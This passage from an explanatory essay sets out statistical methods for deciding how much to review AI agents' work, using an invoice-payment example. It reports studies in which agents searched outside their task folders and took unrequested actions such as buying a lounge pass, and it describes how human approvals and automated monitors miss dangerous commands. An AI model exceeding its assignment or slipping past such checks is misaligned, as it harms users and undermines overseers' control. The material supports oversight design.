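These formulas assume that all steps are equally likely to fail, that failures are independent, and that nobody corrects a failure before the end. Agents often break all three assumptions. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors made later errors more likely in models that answer without reasoning first. The Qwen3 model stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn when it did reason first. Agents also correct some of their own mistakes, so a task can succeed even if several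 steps fail at first.

The most damaging assumption for the p × c rule is that all steps are equally likely to fail. If the five invoice operations fail independently, at least one of them fails in about 20% of months. An analyst who knew only this figure and assumed equal rates would calculate a rate of 4.5% for each operation. The expected loss from changing bank details would then be 0.045 × $20,000, or about $900 instead of $200, and the loss from filing the report would be 90 cents instead of $2. When every operation has the same p, ranking them by expected loss is the same as ranking them by cost, and the analyst learns nothing about which ones fail most.

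### How failures rise with the workload

In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how agents perform as tasks get larger. They built simulated businesses in seven fields, including finance, logistics and manufacturing, and generated 1,050 tasks by linking smaller pieces of work. Later pieces depend on the results of earlier ones, so an agent may have to reuse a document or revise it after a change. They measured each task's workload by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that passed between a reference program and its tools when the program completed the task. The largest tasks had about 16 times the workload of the smallest.

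All five models failed more often on the larger tasks. If failures occurred at a constant rate per unit of work, a model that succeeds at a fraction s of the smallest tasks would succeed at a fraction s^16 of the largest. The last column of the table gives this prediction.

| Model | Success, smallest tasks | Success, largest tasks | Constant-rate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 52.4% | 19% |
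| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.9% | 22.9% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.6% | 8.1% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 26.2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.4% | 1.9% | under 0.1% |

Every model did better on the largest tasks than predicted, probably mainly because the averages combine very different kinds of work. Grok succeeded at 83.3% of the largest tasks in logistics and 70.0% in field maintenance, but at none in research or manufacturing. Making a task longer lowers the success rate only a little if the agent is reliable at that kind of work, and can't lower it further if the agent already fails every time.

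The prediction can also be far too optimistic within a single field. Gemini succeeded at 96.7% of the smallest field maintenance tasks. At a constant rate it would have succeeded at about 58% of the largest, but it failed at all 30 of them. An analyst therefore can't safely calculate an agent's failure rate on long jobs from tests on short ones.

One cause is that agents became worse at recovering from mistakes as tasks grew larger. After a failed check, they met the same goal within seven further checks 87.9% of the time on the smallest tasks and 73.0% on the largest. They also gave up early more often. On the largest tasks, 54.0% of the unsuccessful final answers came from agents that had met less than a quarter of their goals and still had more than half of their permitted tool calls left. On the smallest tasks, the share was 2.4%.

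### Differences between agents that share a model

Two agents that run on the same model can get different results. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) used a cohort study, a method from medicine in which researchers follow a group over time and record what its members do and what happens to them. They followed 106 agents, built on nine models, as each worked through the same 20 data analysis tasks, and 30% of all the answers were wrong or missing. When two agents with the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs.

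This figure does not show that some agents are permanently better than others. If two agents each have the same 10.6% chance of failing at a task, one will fail and the other succeed in 2 × 0.106 × 0.894, or about 19%, of attempts. If every agent had a 30% chance of failing at every task, the figure would be 42%. The model and the task therefore seem to explain much of the variation, but a single trial of one agent is weak evidence about the next.

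There is some evidence of lasting differences in how agents work. Jiang and Colditz found that agents that had more often inspected the data before analysing it in earlier tasks were less likely to fail at the next one, even after adjusting for the model and the task. They estimate that if every agent had checked as often as the most careful quarter, there would have been about 7% fewer wrong or missing answers (confidence interval 0% to 14%). This assumes that the checking itself prevented the errors.

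Their second study shows more clearly that an average can hide large differences between agents. They followed 200 agents through 18 tasks each and recorded when an agent went beyond its assignment, for example by searching the system outside its task folder. Agents did this in 18% of tasks. If every agent had done it at that rate, independently from task to task, about 97% of them would have done it at least once. Only 36% did, but those agents did it in about half of their tasks. A firm that used 18% as p for every agent would review most of them too much and the rest too little. Jiang and Colditz caution that agents may behave differently in ordinary use, since both studies took place in a virtual environment.

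### Letting an agent judge its own risk

A firm could ask an agent to estimate the probability of error in each piece of work, and review only the doubtful pieces. Before relying on the estimates, the firm should compare them with results. If an agent gives a 1% chance of error for each of 500 matches and 25 turn out to be wrong, the actual error rate is 5%. The agent's estimates may still help the firm decide which matches to review first, provided that the ones it doubts more are wrong more often.

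Asking the agent to reconsider is not a safe substitute for a review. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that this can lead models to replace correct answers with wrong ones, and recommends counting these new errors as well as the corrections.

An agent must also act on what it knows about the risk. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 97 tasks in industrial quality control, where an analyst must check that the data are sound before going further. For example, if a gauge is too unreliable, any conclusions about why a factory's parts vary in size will be worthless. The benchmark includes pairs of tasks that present the same decision with different data, so that the agent should go on in one version and stop or change course in the other.

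The 13 models tested decided correctly 92% of the time when they should have gone on, but only 19% of the time when they should not have. Not knowing the test results does not explain most of these errors. In 272 of the decisions where going on was wrong, the agent had reported the correct test values, yet it took the wrong route in 201 of them. In 174 of those cases, it had the test result before it ran the analysis that the result ruled out.

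Under the automatic scoring, an agent fails if it runs a forbidden calculation, even if it leaves the result out of its report. Peng and colleagues therefore had experts read a sample of reports from 11 of the agents without knowing which agent had written each one. Their findings suggest that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where the agent should have stopped or changed course (interval 31% to 61%). This is lower than the automatic scoring's 81% failure rate, but much too high for a firm to leave the decision to the agent.

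Telling the agents they were allowed to stop helped some of them. The highest-ranked model's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% in cases where it should not have continued, but fell from 82% to 67% in cases where it should have, because it stopped too often. The other 12 models stayed below 50% in cases where they should not have continued.

These results also show that p depends on how often a job requires the agent to stop. An agent that is wrong 8% of the time when it should go on and 81% of the time when it should stop would make the wrong decision about 12% of the time if it should stop at one decision in 20, and about 26% of the time if it should stop at one in four. A firm that tested the agent only on clean data, where it should always go on, would find a failure rate of 8%.

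It is therefore safer to have the agent report a measurement and let a program determine what happens next. In the invoice example, a program could block any change of bank details until an employee has recorded a phone call to the supplier. This works because the program controls access to the payment system. A program could not enforce many of the decisions in DMAIC-Bench this way, because the agent already has all the data it needs for the forbidden analysis.

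### When an estimate goes out of date

A failure rate is specific to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings. If the provider updates the model, the old rate may no longer apply, even if the new model is better on average. Suppose an update halves the agent's failures across all its work but doubles its failure rate for changing bank details, from 1% to 2%. The expected loss from those changes would rise from $200 to $400 a month. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen did better than DeepSeek on the smallest tasks and worse on the largest, so a firm switching between them could also gain or lose, depending on the size of its jobs.

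A small change in the instructions can have a similar effect, as Peng and colleagues found when they gave the models permission to stop. Firms often change an agent's instructions to fix one problem and may not check whether the change created another.

The change in p may also come from outside the firm. If the bank's website switches from day-first to month-first dates, an agent that has scheduled 1,000 payments correctly may start to enter 4 May as 5 April. It would then make the same mistake with every payment whose date is valid both ways, until somebody noticed. The 1,000 earlier successes provide little evidence of how often the agent fails on the changed website. Fraudsters can also change p deliberately, by sending different forgeries until they find a kind that the agent accepts.

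A firm can prepare for this by recording the model version, instructions and tools with each estimate, and by keeping a set of past cases with known answers. It can run the agent on these cases after any known change, and at regular intervals to detect unannounced ones. Saved cases will not reveal a change to a live website, so the firm also needs to check a sample of current work.

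## Using the rule when the failure rate is unknown

When there are no data on failures, Annett allows the analyst to estimate p. A supervisor who has watched checkout clerks for years can estimate how often they fail. Nobody has that much experience with an AI agent released last month, so an estimate of its failure rate may be little more than a guess. But under the p × c rule, the analyst only has to compare the expected loss with a tolerance, and can sometimes do this knowing very little about p.

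### The break-even probability

An operation passes the rule if p × c ≤ t, where t is the tolerance. Dividing both sides by c gives

p ≤ t / c

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The analyst doesn't need to know p itself, only whether it is below this value.

In the invoice example, the tolerance for each leaf was $20. A missed invoice costs $40, so the break-even probability is 20/40 = 0.5, and the operation passes unless the agent fails more than half the time. An employee who has watched the agent for a few months can probably tell whether it fails that often. A faulty report costs only $20, so that operation passes even if every report is wrong.

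Paying a fraudster costs $20,000, which gives a break-even probability of 0.001. Nobody can tell from general impressions whether an agent fails once in 200 months or once in 2,000, because in either case the firm will probably see no failures for years. An unknown p is therefore mainly a problem for expensive failures. (It also matters much less when a firm decides how far apart to place checkpoints.)

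The $20 limit applies to each leaf operation and is separate from the firm's $80 limit on the whole task. Five operations at the $20 limit would together lose $100 a month, so the analyst still has to check the total against the $80 limit.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has done an operation n times, somebody has checked every run, and none failed. The observed failure rate is zero, but the agent may have been lucky. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising the record would be. By convention, statisticians rule out values of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out is the solution of

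(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not had a disastrous complication with a procedure. After 100 operations without one, a surgeon still can't rule out a risk of 3%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects not observed in a drug's trials, although the result can make some of them look more common than they are.

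To show that p is below the break-even probability t/c, a firm needs 3/n ≤ t/c, or

n ≥ 3 × c / t

The amount of evidence is proportional to the cost of a failure. With a tolerance of $20 and one run a month, the invoice operations need the following records:

| Cost of failure | Break-even probability | Clean runs needed | Time at one run a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 months |
| $300 | 0.067 | 45 | almost 4 years |
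| $1,500 | 0.013 | 225 | almost 19 years |
| $20,000 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 250 years |

The approximation is slightly too strict for short records, and five clean runs would be enough for the $40 failure. For the $20,000 failure, waiting for 3,000 clean runs is impractical. It would also be expensive, since an agent exactly at break-even would fail about three times in that many runs, costing the firm about $60,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the firm would then need about 4,700 runs in total.

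The 95% confidence level is only a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* presents a version of the formula for other levels. At 50% confidence the bound is about 0.7/n, and at 99% it is about 4.6/n, so the $20,000 failure requires between about 700 and 4,600 runs, depending on the level chosen. The p × c rule does not determine which level to use.

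Bounds also become too pessimistic when an analyst adds them up, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Suppose the agent completes 100 months without a failure in any of the five operations. The upper bound for each operation is 3%, and the five bounds add up to 15%. But the whole task also has a clean record of 100 runs, so its own upper bound is 3%. Adding leaves to the tree raises the sum, although the record is the same. It is better to calculate a bound for the whole task from the whole task's record.

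### Testing faster than real time

Engineers met this limit decades ago in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found that an observer with no prior opinion who has seen a program run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. To give even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

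Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy until its first failure would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

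Butler and Finelli also worked out an exception that is more encouraging for office work. Systems that receive inputs slowly need less testing time, because the requirement depends on the number of inputs tested. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives a single input a month needs only 16 days. Butler and Finelli set slow systems aside because their concern was real-time control. They also cautioned that such systems usually take longer to process each input, and that somebody has to determine whether each answer is correct.

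An agent that pays invoices once a month is a slow system in this sense. A firm could run many copies of it and simulate 3,000 months in days, but an employee would need 1,000 hours to check the results at 20 minutes each.

The firm can save most of that work by testing only the cases that matter. The earlier estimate was that forged notices of new bank details arrive in 2.5% of months. Of 3,000 simulated months, about 2,925 would contain no forgery and would reveal nothing about how the agent handles one. The firm can instead send the agent 75 forged notices. If it rejects them all, the rule of three limits its acceptance rate to 3/75 = 4%, and the chance of paying a fraudster in any month to

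0.025 × 0.04 = 0.001

which is the break-even probability. An agent that accepts 30% of forgeries, as the earlier estimate assumed, would probably fail within the first few notices, and the firm would know that it needed the phone call to the supplier.

This shortcut depends on the 2.5% being right and on the test forgeries resembling the ones fraudsters will send. The test forgeries must also differ from one another, because an agent's repeated attempts at one task tend to end the same way. Testing the agent on 75 copies of the same forgery would provide little more evidence than testing it on one.

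In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument after about 20 years and found a similar shift. Cheap, fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test equipment and its way of telling right answers from wrong ones. A firm that has another AI model grade its agent's 3,000 runs faces the same doubt, particularly if the same forgeries fool both models. Littlewood and Strigini also deny ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can prove about software, and say the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

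Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards can also produce a small number, but this again assumes that they fail independently. *Human Reliability Analysis: a critique and review for managers* (French, Bedford and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of seven barriers that each fail one time in ten. If they were independent, all seven would fail together only once in 10 million times. At Chernobyl, the pressure to finish an experiment within a fixed time led operators to compromise several barriers at once. Multiplying the forgery figures is safer because 4% is the rate at which the agent accepts a forgery once it has arrived, so the calculation does not assume independence.

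A firm can also change the task so that it doesn't need such a small p. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed more safety than that had to add separate protection. The invoice firm could pay any new account no more than $1,000 at first, until the supplier confirms that the money has arrived. This lowers c from $20,000 to $1,000, raises the break-even probability to 0.02, and reduces the evidence needed from 3,000 clean runs to 150.

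### Bayesian estimates

The rule of three gives an upper bound on p, but expected loss is an average, so the natural figure to put into p × c is an average value of p, which Bayesian statistics provides. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each value of p seemed before the runs, and then gives more weight to the values that make the observed record more likely.

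The simplest prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Statisticians call it the uniform prior. After n clean runs, each value has a weight of (1 − p)^n, and the mean is

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1 / (n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Littlewood and Strigini use the same result to judge methods of developing software. If a company's method has produced ten reliable programs out of ten, there is still a chance of 1/12, or about 8%, that the next one will fall short.

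The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1. Its mean after n clean runs is 0.5/(n + 1). To bring the mean down to 0.001, the firm needs 998 clean runs with the uniform prior or 499 with the Jeffreys prior. At one run a month, that takes 83 or 42 years. Both are much shorter than 250 years, because the mean reaches 0.001 after fewer clean runs than the 95% bound does, but they are still too long to be of much use to the firm.

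Two priors that are both meant to express ignorance give answers that differ by a factor of two. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* raises this objection and recommends using whatever information is available. It also warns that cautious bounds and uninformative priors can backfire in later decisions, and it favours candid estimates over cautious ones. Before the first run, both priors have a mean of 0.5, which implies that the agent will pay a fraudster every other month, and nobody who believed that would give it access to a bank account.

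Suppose instead that tests of a similar agent suggest a failure rate of about 1 in 200, and that the analyst gives this evidence the weight of 200 runs. The mean after n clean runs becomes 1/(200 + n), and the firm needs 800 more runs. A bolder analyst who starts with a mean of 1 in 2,000 can pass the operation with no runs, based entirely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who can test a program for only a thousand hours, but needs to believe it will typically run for a million without failing, must more or less have believed this at the start. They insist that strong priors need a scientific foundation, and note that software engineering has a long history of confident claims with little evidence.

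An informative prior is better than ignoring what is already known, but the person who chooses it may also want to stop paying for reviews. A sensible precaution is to write the prior down before the tests and check whether a more sceptical colleague's prior would change the decision. If the agent changes, both analysts should give less weight to evidence from before the change.

### When the uncertainty about p matters

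For a single run, only the mean of p matters. Suppose a firm knows that agent A fails once in 1,000 runs. It is less sure about agent B, which has a 90% chance of never failing and a 10% chance of failing once in 100 runs. The mean for B is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, the same as for A. If a failure costs $20,000, the expected loss on the next run is $20 for either agent, so a firm that will use the agent only once has no reason to prefer one to the other.

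Over 5,000 runs, both agents have an expected total of five failures, or $100,000. But A will almost certainly have between 0 and 12 failures, while B will have either none or about 50, which would cost $1 million. The general formula for the variance of the number of failures in n runs is

n × m × (1 − m) + n × (n − 1) × v

where m is the mean of p and v is the variance that expresses uncertainty about p. For a single run, n − 1 is zero and v drops out. For many runs, the second term grows with the square of n and soon dominates. With agent B and 5,000 runs, the first term is about 5 and the second about 225.

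A firm that could not survive a $1 million loss should therefore prefer agent A, although p × c is the same for both. The same reasoning applies to a company that sells one agent to thousands of customers. If the agent has an unknown weakness, many customers may suffer losses at the same time, so an insurer can't rely on these losses averaging out.

The uncertainty also makes review more useful, because the firm can learn which version of B it has. If B completes 300 reviewed runs without a failure, the chance that it is the bad version falls from 10% to about 0.5%, and its expected loss falls from $20 to about $1 a run. If B fails even once, the firm knows that it has the bad version, with an expected loss of $200 a run. Reviewing 300 of agent A's runs would not improve the firm's estimate of A's failure rate, which it already knows. A review of an unfamiliar agent can therefore be worth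 more than the loss it might prevent on that run, because it also helps the firm decide how to treat thousands of later runs.

### Grading by severity and control

Some safety engineers leave p out. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, uses probability and severity to assess most hazards. For software, it says that the failure probability of a single function is difficult to determine at best and cannot be based on historical data. Engineers instead grade the function by how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has.

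The standard has four grades of severity. The lowest covers losses under $100,000, and the highest covers deaths and losses of at least $10 million. It also has five grades for how much control the software has. The highest covers software that acts on dangerous equipment when nobody could intervene in time. The second covers software that leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to step in, and the third covers software whose commands somebody or something else must complete. The fourth covers software that only informs an operator's decisions, and the fifth covers software that has no effect on safety.

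The two grades determine how much checking the software needs. For autonomous software that could kill someone, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. If the same software only informs an operator, they can skip the analysis of design and code. If a team doesn't do the required work at the highest level, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and a manager must either pay for the work or formally propose accepting the risk.

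The current edition is Change 1 of September 2023, which a standards catalogue lists as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The Department of the Air Force (2026) issued a supplement in May for one of its test centres. The supplement still uses the software grades, with small changes, and forbids analysts to leave out a hazard because they can't quantify it. It also puts the rate of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1, so an analyst who relies on a person as a major safeguard can't claim the lowest accident probabilities.

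A firm could adapt this scheme to an agent, but it would need its own grades of severity, since every failure in the invoice example falls in the military standard's lowest grade. An agent that changes bank details by itself would have a higher grade of control than one that only drafts the change for an employee to complete. Severity and control are both easier to establish than p, and a lucky run of months without failures doesn't change either grade.

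But ignoring p can focus review on the wrong errors. A $1,500 error that happens in one run out of ten has an expected loss of $150 per run, while a $20,000 error that happens once in 100,000 runs has an expected loss of 20 cents. With equal control, a severity scheme would give more attention to the $20,000 error. It also doesn't reduce review for an agent that has done good work. And it may overstate the protection that people provide, since it counts an employee who approves every draft without reading it as having control, even though that employee won't catch errors.

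### Minimising regret

Minimax regret, another rule from decision theory, doesn't need p. Suppose a review costs r and always catches a failure, which would otherwise cost c. Someone who knew p would review if p × c were greater than r, so their expected cost would be the smaller of the two. The regret of a choice is how much its expected cost exceeds that amount. The rule is to make the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest.

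Reviewing costs r whatever p is. Its regret is largest when p = 0, because the agent never fails and the whole price is wasted:

largest regret of reviewing = r

Not reviewing costs p × c on average. Its regret is largest when p = 1, because the firm loses c when it could have paid r:

largest regret of not reviewing = c − r

The firm should review if r is less than c − r, that is, if

c > 2r

With a $30 review, the firm would check for the $300 matching error but not for the $40 late fee.

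It can do better by reviewing a random share q of the runs. If the agent never fails, the average regret is q × r. If it always fails, the average regret is (1 − q) × (c − r). Raising q makes the first larger and the second smaller, so the worst case is least bad when the two are equal:

q × r = (1 − q) × (c − r), which gives q = (c − r) / c

For the late fee, q is (40 − 30)/40 = 25%, and the largest average regret is $7.50 instead of $10. For the $300 error, q is 90%, and for the $20,000 error, it is 99.85%.

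The rule's main fault is that it gives weight to the possibility that the agent always fails. The firm would get the same condition, c > 2r, by assuming that p is one half, and few people would give a job to an agent that failed half the time. The rule also gives the same answer after 1,000 clean runs as before the first one. Randomising limits only the average regret, so a firm can still lose $20,000 on a single unreviewed run.

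A bound on p removes much of the problem. If the firm can show that p is at most b, the worst case without a review is b × c − r instead of c − r, and the firm should review only if b × c > 2r. After n clean runs, the rule of three gives b = 3/n, which is 0.03 for 100 runs. For the matching error, b × c is then $9, so the firm can stop paying $30 for reviews. For the $20,000 error it is $600, so the reviews should continue. They could stop after 3c/(2r) clean runs, which is 1,000 in this case. This calculation assumes that a review catches every failure, and a review that misses some is worth less.

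### Relaxing and tightening reviews

A firm can adjust its level of review as results come in, as factories have long done when inspecting goods for defects. This practice belongs to a field called acceptance sampling. One simple scheme is to inspect every item until a certain number in a row are good, then inspect only a random sample, and return to inspecting everything as soon as the sample contains a defect.

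Suppose a firm uses this scheme for matching invoices to orders, where a failure costs $300. It reviews every run until 20 in a row are clean, then reviews a random 10%. After any failure that a review finds, it corrects the failure and goes back to reviewing every run. If s = 1 − p is the chance that a run succeeds, the average lengths of the two phases are

full review: (1 − s²⁰) / (p × s²⁰) runs

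sampling: 1 / (0.1 × p) runs

For an agent that fails 10% of the time, these are about 72 and 100 runs. The firm skips the review on 90 of the 172, or 52%. The expected loss per run is therefore 0.10 × 0.52 × $300, or about $16. Other failure rates give these results:

| Failure rate | Share of runs reviewed | Expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | $2.64 |
| 4% | 20% | $9.59 |
| 10% | 48% | $15.67 |
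| 30% | 99% | $0.64 |

The expected loss is at most about $15.70 at any failure rate, so the operation stays within its $20 tolerance even though nobody knows p. A good agent soon qualifies for light review and does little harm under it, while a bad one almost never gets 20 clean runs in a row. The largest loss comes from a mediocre agent, which passes often enough to escape review about half the time.

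This guarantee is a long-run average, and it holds only if p stays constant and reviews catch every failure. It is also much weaker for expensive failures. To keep the $20,000 failure within the same tolerance, the firm would need about 1,100 clean runs before it could relax to 10%. At one run a month, that would take about 90 years, so the firm would in effect have to review every run.

Sampling is also slow to detect a change. If an update makes the agent worse, each failure has only a 10% chance of being in the sample, so on average nine failures get through before a review finds one. This is true whether the agent now fails once a day or once a year. Nine matching errors cost $2,700, which the firm may accept, but nine payments to fraudsters cost $180,000. A firm should therefore return to full review after any update it knows about, without waiting for a failure.

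After a failure, the firm will probably also change the agent's instructions, and it can't assume that the change worked. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to become confident it hasn't is to run the program for a long time afterwards. Repairs also become less useful over time, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one large set of software products, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A firm that has fixed its agent's ten most frequent mistakes may still have many rare ones, and some of those may be expensive.

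The scheme works only if the firm keeps reviewing some of the work. Once it stops, it again learns only about the failures that somebody happens to notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. *Missing data as data* uses burglary as its example. If 99% of a city's residents report that they have not been burgled, that is better evidence that burglaries are rare than the same report from 10%.

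The rule of three can take this into account. Only reviewed runs count towards n, and if a review catches a failure with probability d, the upper bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 runs, and the firm reviewed 100 of them with a check that catches half of all failures and found no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(100 × 0.5) = 6%. Treating all 1,000 runs as clean would give 0.3%. The firm must choose the reviewed runs at random, because if the reviewers pick the easy ones, or the agent picks the ones it is sure of, the sample will look better than the rest. To estimate d, the share of failures the check catches, the firm can plant errors in some of the work and count how many the reviewers find.

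## What reviews cost and how far apart to place them

The p × c rule leaves out the price of a review and the chance that the review misses the failure. In the invoice example, the firm added a phone call and a comparison program because two operations lost too much money, but it never asked whether either check was worth its price. In a long task, the firm also has to decide how much work the agent may do between reviews.

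### When a single review pays

Suppose a review costs r and catches a share d of the failures before they do harm. Without it, the firm loses p × c on average. With it, the firm pays r and still loses p × c × (1 − d) through the failures that the review misses. The review is the cheaper choice if

r + p × c × (1 − d) < p × c, which means p × c × d > r

The phone call about new bank details, which stops nine forgeries in ten, saves the firm $135 a month. If the calls take an employee 20 minutes a month at $30 an hour, they cost $10, leaving a net saving of $125. The program that compares account numbers saves $36 a month. If it costs $500 to write and $2 a month to run, it takes about 15 months to pay for itself, so a firm that expects to replace the agent within a year should look for a cheaper check.

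Dividing both sides by d gives p × c > r / d. This is the stopping rule with r / d as the tolerance, so stakeholders can calculate the tolerance from the price and quality of the best available review instead of choosing it themselves. For the phone call, r / d is about $11. A tolerance chosen without regard to prices can be too high or too low. With the firm's limit of $20 per leaf, the analyst would ignore an expected loss of $15 that a $5 review could halve, and would demand action on an expected loss of $30 when the only available review costs $40. The firm still needs a separate limit for losses that would ruin it or seriously harm other people.

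A review can also reject good work. If it stops a share f of the successful runs, and each false alarm costs a, the condition becomes

p × c × d > r + (1 − p) × f × a

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code's automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The agent usually tries another way, so *a* is close to zero. If a check wrongly held up a payroll, *a* would be much larger.

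A second review can prevent only the losses that the first one misses. After the phone call, $15 of expected loss remains each month, so another check that catches nine failures in ten saves at most $13.50 a month. It saves less if both checks tend to miss the same forgeries.

### AI reviewers that check everything or nothing

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested whether AI reviewers follow this arithmetic. One AI agent writes a short brief with nine financial figures about three companies, and another reviews it by looking up lines in the companies' published accounts. The reviewer's instructions put the price of a lookup at 3 minutes and the cost of an error that reaches the client at 10 hours. Nine lookups cover the whole brief and catch every error, so a full check pays if

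p × 600 > 27, which means p > 4.5%

Lijo varied the true error rate across 120 reviews and told the reviewer the rate each time. In 96% of the reviews, the reviewer looked up either nothing or all nine lines. At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer looked up nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, 54% of reviews covered every line, and at 10% or more, all of them did. The reviewer switched from no lookups to a full check at roughly the error rate where a full check becomes worthwhile under the formula.

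But the reviewer rarely considered a partial check. In other trials, Lijo limited the number of lookups and found that a single one caught 32% of the planted errors, because the reviewer was fairly good at picking the suspicious line. One lookup takes 3 minutes, so it is worthwhile when p exceeds 3 / (600 × 0.32), or about 1.6%. The other eight take 24 minutes and catch the remaining 68%, so they are worthwhile only when p exceeds 24 / (600 × 0.68), or about 5.9%. Between those rates, it is best to look up one line. These thresholds are rough because the 32% comes from 25 drafts. The reviewer's all-or-nothing habit wasted less than four minutes per brief.

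A wrong estimate of p did far more damage. When 30% of the drafts contained an error but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when the reviewer was given the true rate. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 0.225 × 600 = 135 minutes to errors. In another set of 40 reviews, Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of those reviews, the reviewer wrote that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

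Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error, so these failures came from a lack of effort rather than skill. The experiment tested only one reviewing model, on planted errors. Still, the result is a good reason not to tell a reviewer that an agent is reliable unless someone has measured its reliability on the same kind of work.

Lijo also asks how long a person should go on checking. In his model, an error takes κ minutes to find on average, and the chance of still not having found it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). Finding the error costs R minutes of repair, and missing it costs c. Apart from a constant, the expected cost is

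V + p × (c − R) × e^(−V/κ)

The checker should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute. At that point, the chance that an error gets through is κ / (c − R), whatever p was at the start. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, this is 0.85%. The checker should then spend about 12 minutes if p is 10%, less than one minute if p is 1%, and no time if p is below 0.85%. A better agent therefore reduces checking time, but it does not reduce the errors that get through until its error rate falls below 0.85%.

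In this model, it is safer to trust an agent too little than too much. If the estimated and true values of p are both high enough to justify some checking, a person who underestimates p tenfold loses an average of 33.5 minutes per task, while one who overestimates it tenfold loses 7 minutes.

### How carefully people review

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's earlier article, but these rates don't measure d, since most of the actions are probably harmless. The interview study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to get on with the work.

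Anthropic measured d more directly with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

If a person paid $60 an hour spends 10 seconds on each prompt, each prompt costs about 17 cents. A prompt is then worth showing if the action's expected loss is more than about $1 when d is 17%, or about $3.30 when d is 5%. The same prompt can therefore stop being worth showing if d falls during the day.

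The comparison probably makes the automated check look better than it should. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic sells the product that contains the check. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. Anthropic advises against using the check in place of careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

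People did much better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's requests. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. The higher figure is to be expected, because more than a third of the actions were unrequested and the prompts described them in plain language. It may understate how careful people were, since some may have welcomed an unrequested action. For example, 30 of the 34 allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm the flight.

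Yan's results also give some reason to doubt that fewer prompts make people more attentive. For a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. Participants in this group blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than those who saw every action. A third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, and their total time, including writing the rules, was not reliably shorter. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so these results don't contradict the decline that Anthropic found over longer sessions.

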